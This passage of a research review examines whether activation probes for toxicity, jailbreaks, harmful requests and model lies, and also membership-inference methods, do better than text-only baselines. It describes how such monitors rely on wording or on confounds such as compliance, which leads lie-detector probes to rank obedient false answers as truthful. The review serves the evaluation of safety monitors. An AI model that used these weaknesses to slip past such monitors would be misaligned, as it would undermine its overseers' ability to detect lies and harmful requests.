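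A word baseline cannot reveal problems with the labels. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the evaluation texts, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87 per cent of the time and with each other 78 per cent of the time.

### Toxicity, jailbreaks and sentiment

Word baselines do much better on some other detection tasks. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained probes on one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and transferred them to others by aligning the models' activations on unlabelled texts. They compared the transferred probes with a TF-IDF classifier trained on each dataset's text. One task was to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules.

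They also ran two harder tests. The first excluded every test text containing any of the 50 most predictive words. The second used equal numbers of positive and negative texts with similar vocabulary. The table gives the AUC of the word classifier and of the probe transferred to Qwen-2.5-3B.

| Task | Standard test: words / probe | Without the top 50 words: words / probe | Matched vocabulary: words / probe |
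|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.904 / 0.951 | 0.751 / 0.969 | 0.706 / 0.852 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.982 / 0.934 | not possible | 0.828 / 0.778 |
| Sentiment | 0.845 / 0.966 | 0.702 / 0.944 | 0.831 / 0.969 |
| Moderation | 0.867 / 0.836 | 0.784 / 0.907 | 0.725 / 0.767 |

The probe's advantage is clearest on sentiment, where phrases such as "not bad" mean something different from their separate words. For jailbreaks, the first harder test was impossible because every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of the 50 words. Even the original probe on Qwen-2.5-7B, with an AUC of 0.974, did no better than the word classifier. This dataset therefore provides no evidence that a probe detects anything about jailbreaks beyond their vocabulary.

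Lee and Kondor conclude that the probes are more robust than the word classifiers, but their first harder test favours the probes because it removes the words most useful to the word classifier. The matched test is fairer, and the toxicity probe lost 10 points on it as well. The probe may have relied partly on vocabulary, or the matched texts may be harder to classify.

A word baseline, like any partial-input baseline, is weaker when its training set is small. With 25 labelled texts, the sentiment classifier had an AUC of only 0.54. Lee and Kondor contrast such scores with those of the transferred probes, which needed no labels for the new model. But the original probes needed labels, and whether a text is toxic does not depend on which model processes it. A word classifier could use the same labels and would not need transferring, so the fair comparison is between the transferred probes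 and a word classifier trained on all the labels.

### Harmful requests with matched wording

A word baseline and a probe may use different information even when they are equally accurate. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes that detect malicious requests rely on wording. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on data like their training data, and simple classifiers based on short word sequences mostly exceeded 95 per cent. These scores made it plausible that the probes relied on wording but could not prove it.

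Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious request with something harmless while keeping the structure, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes recognised only 8 to 37 per cent of the new requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased a selection of these requests, the figure rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. The probes therefore relied heavily on how a request was phrased. However, their harmless training examples came from general collections of instructions, which probably contained few requests phrased like the malicious ones. This training data did little to prevent the probes from relying on phrasing, so the result is better evidence about these probes than about what the activations contain.

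*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) compares probes for five models with two TF-IDF word classifiers, all trained on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests. On a broad test, the probes had AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999, and the word classifiers had AUCs of 0.976 and 0.987. Schwarz then tested them on 70 pairs of requests about the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. The word classifiers fell nearly to chance, with AUCs of 0.535 to 0.567, while the probes fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The probes had therefore used some information that the word classifiers lacked, though the broad test barely showed this difference.

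The probes were still not accurate enough for practical use. With the threshold chosen on the easy data, they caught 94 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69 to 99 per cent of the legitimate ones. After training on matched pairs, probes could distinguish the two in the three models that Schwarz tested this way. The models' activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the original probes had not learned to use it because they could separate the easy classes without it.

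A probe's lead over text-only classifiers also varies with the test set. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which alarming words appear in both harmless and harmful requests ("kill a Python process" and "kill a person"). Probes for four models beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC. On a second collection, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

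### Confounds that a word baseline misses

A probe that easily beats a word-frequency baseline may still track the wrong property. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a language model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than that of a TF-IDF classifier, but only 0.033 higher (95 per cent interval −0.074 to 0.141) than that of a baseline that used only the uncertainty of the model's output, which reached 0.727. The probe may therefore largely be measuring how unsure the model is. Comparison with a TF-IDF classifier can't test for that, so an auditor needs a separate comparison for each rival explanation.

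The most thorough example is *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the answer the model consistently gives as an ordinary helpful assistant. The test data contain 8,916 answers that three language models gave to factual questions, both as that assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

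In this first version, the system prompt (the opening instruction that sets the model's role) gives away the label, because every false answer follows a character prompt. Several earlier probes learned from data with the same flaw, where the prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version that puts both the true and the false answer after the character prompt. They also identified three further properties that probably went with truth in earlier training data, and built a test for each in which the link is reversed:

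- **Likelihood.** A model usually finds true statements more probable than false ones. In the test, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- **Persona belief.** Earlier training data did not separate the assistant's beliefs from those of a character the model is playing. The test gives the character a private false belief, for example that 7 × 6 = 13.
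- **Compliance.** A false statement usually goes against what the model was asked or trained to do. In the test, the model has to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

The table shows the AUC of five earlier kinds of probe and a new one on Llama-3.3-70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

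| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
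| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New training data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All five earlier probes have good results in the first column but fail the compliance test. Training one probe on replies to identical prompts removed the prompt as a cue, but that probe still ranked the obedient false answer higher in about 97 per cent of comparisons.

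The new probe was trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, in three equally common formats. In the first two, the user asks for a fact and the reply is a true or false statement, either affirmative or negated. In the third, the system prompt tells the model to answer a yes-or-no question incorrectly, and the training set includes both answers, labelled by whether they are correct. A probe that relied on compliance or likelihood would misclassify this third of the data, so the format provides counterexamples that the earlier training sets lacked.

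Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores on the three confound tests are unsurprising, since they designed the training data with these confounds in mind. The improvement on the characters is better evidence, because none of them appears in the training data. When both answers had the same character prompt, the new probe scored 0.976, while the earlier probe with the most similar training data scored 0.885.

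The three tests do not cover every confound. On Gemma 4, another model, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three but had an AUC of 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt, so something else must have caused the failure. Wording may also be a cue in the character data, since a conspiracy theorist's answer may sound different from an assistant's whether or not it is true. Training a word classifier on some characters and testing it on others would show how well wording alone predicts the label. The results also depend on how a lie is defined. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs is wrong by the definition used here, but it would be right if the task were to detect statements that the character does not believe.

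An accurate truth probe may not use the same information as the model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of features and ranked them by their weight in a truth probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's true-or-false answers. Only about 12 per cent of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing 16 of these shared features changed 13 per cent of the model's answers, while removing 16 that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. A monitor can work without using the model's own features, but its accuracy is then weak evidence of how the model reaches its answers.

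### Detecting training texts without consulting the model

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data, for example to find copyrighted works or leaked test questions. To evaluate a method, researchers need texts the model was trained on (members) and texts it wasn't trained on (non-members). For most large models, nobody outside the developer has a random sample of each, so researchers collect the two groups separately.

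In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024), simple classifiers that did not use the model beat the best published methods on all eight datasets. Some scores in the table are AUCs, and the others are the share of members detected when the classifier wrongly flags 1 or 5 per cent of non-members.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published method | Without the model | What gave members away |
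|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | detected at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% | words and dates |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 | words |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 | short phrases |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 | words |
| arXiv, all against one month | detected at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% | years of cited papers |
| arXiv, one month against one month | detected at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% | rare terms |
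| LAION-MI | detected at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% | unusual characters |
| Gutenberg | detected at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% | formatting of the preface |

Most of these cues come from date differences between members and non-members. WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Checking only whether a text mentions any date from 2023 onwards detected 52.3 per cent of members.

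Matching members and non-members on obvious features did not remove the other differences between them. The Gutenberg dataset contains books from the same period in both groups, but Project Gutenberg had added the non-members to its site later, after changing the web links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html". In LAION-MI, the non-member captions had gone through a translation program, which did not produce certain characters found in the originals.

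Das and colleagues conclude that the existing evaluations provide no information about whether a model reveals its training data. However, the scores do not prove that the published methods used the same cues. Most of the blind classifiers learned from labelled members and non-members, which gave them an advantage over methods that only query the model. On three datasets, they still scored less than one point higher than the published methods. A published method could combine real evidence of membership with these cues, and results on these datasets cannot separate the two. Some direct evidence that the cues matter comes from earlier work, cited by Das and colleagues, in which membership inference methods improved as the time gap between members and non-members grew.

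Researchers later tried to narrow that gap. Meeus and colleagues first paired arXiv papers from March 2023 with all earlier ones, then built a second dataset with members only from February 2023. The best method's detection rate fell from 5.9 to 2.5 per cent, where guessing would give 1 per cent. Papers from the two months still differed, as those from March were about 25 times as likely to mention "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month.

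A random split solves the problem more reliably. If chance alone decides which texts go into training, a classifier that doesn't use the model should do no better than guessing. The Pile, a public text collection, has an official test set, and researchers have already used models trained on the Pile for such evaluations. Das and colleagues also recommend DataComp and DataComp-LM, whose makers trained models on random samples of much larger pools. Many of those models were trained on a filtered version of their sample, so an evaluator has to apply the same filter to the non-members. Where no random split exists, Das and colleagues recommend comparing every new method with a strong classifier that doesn't use the model.
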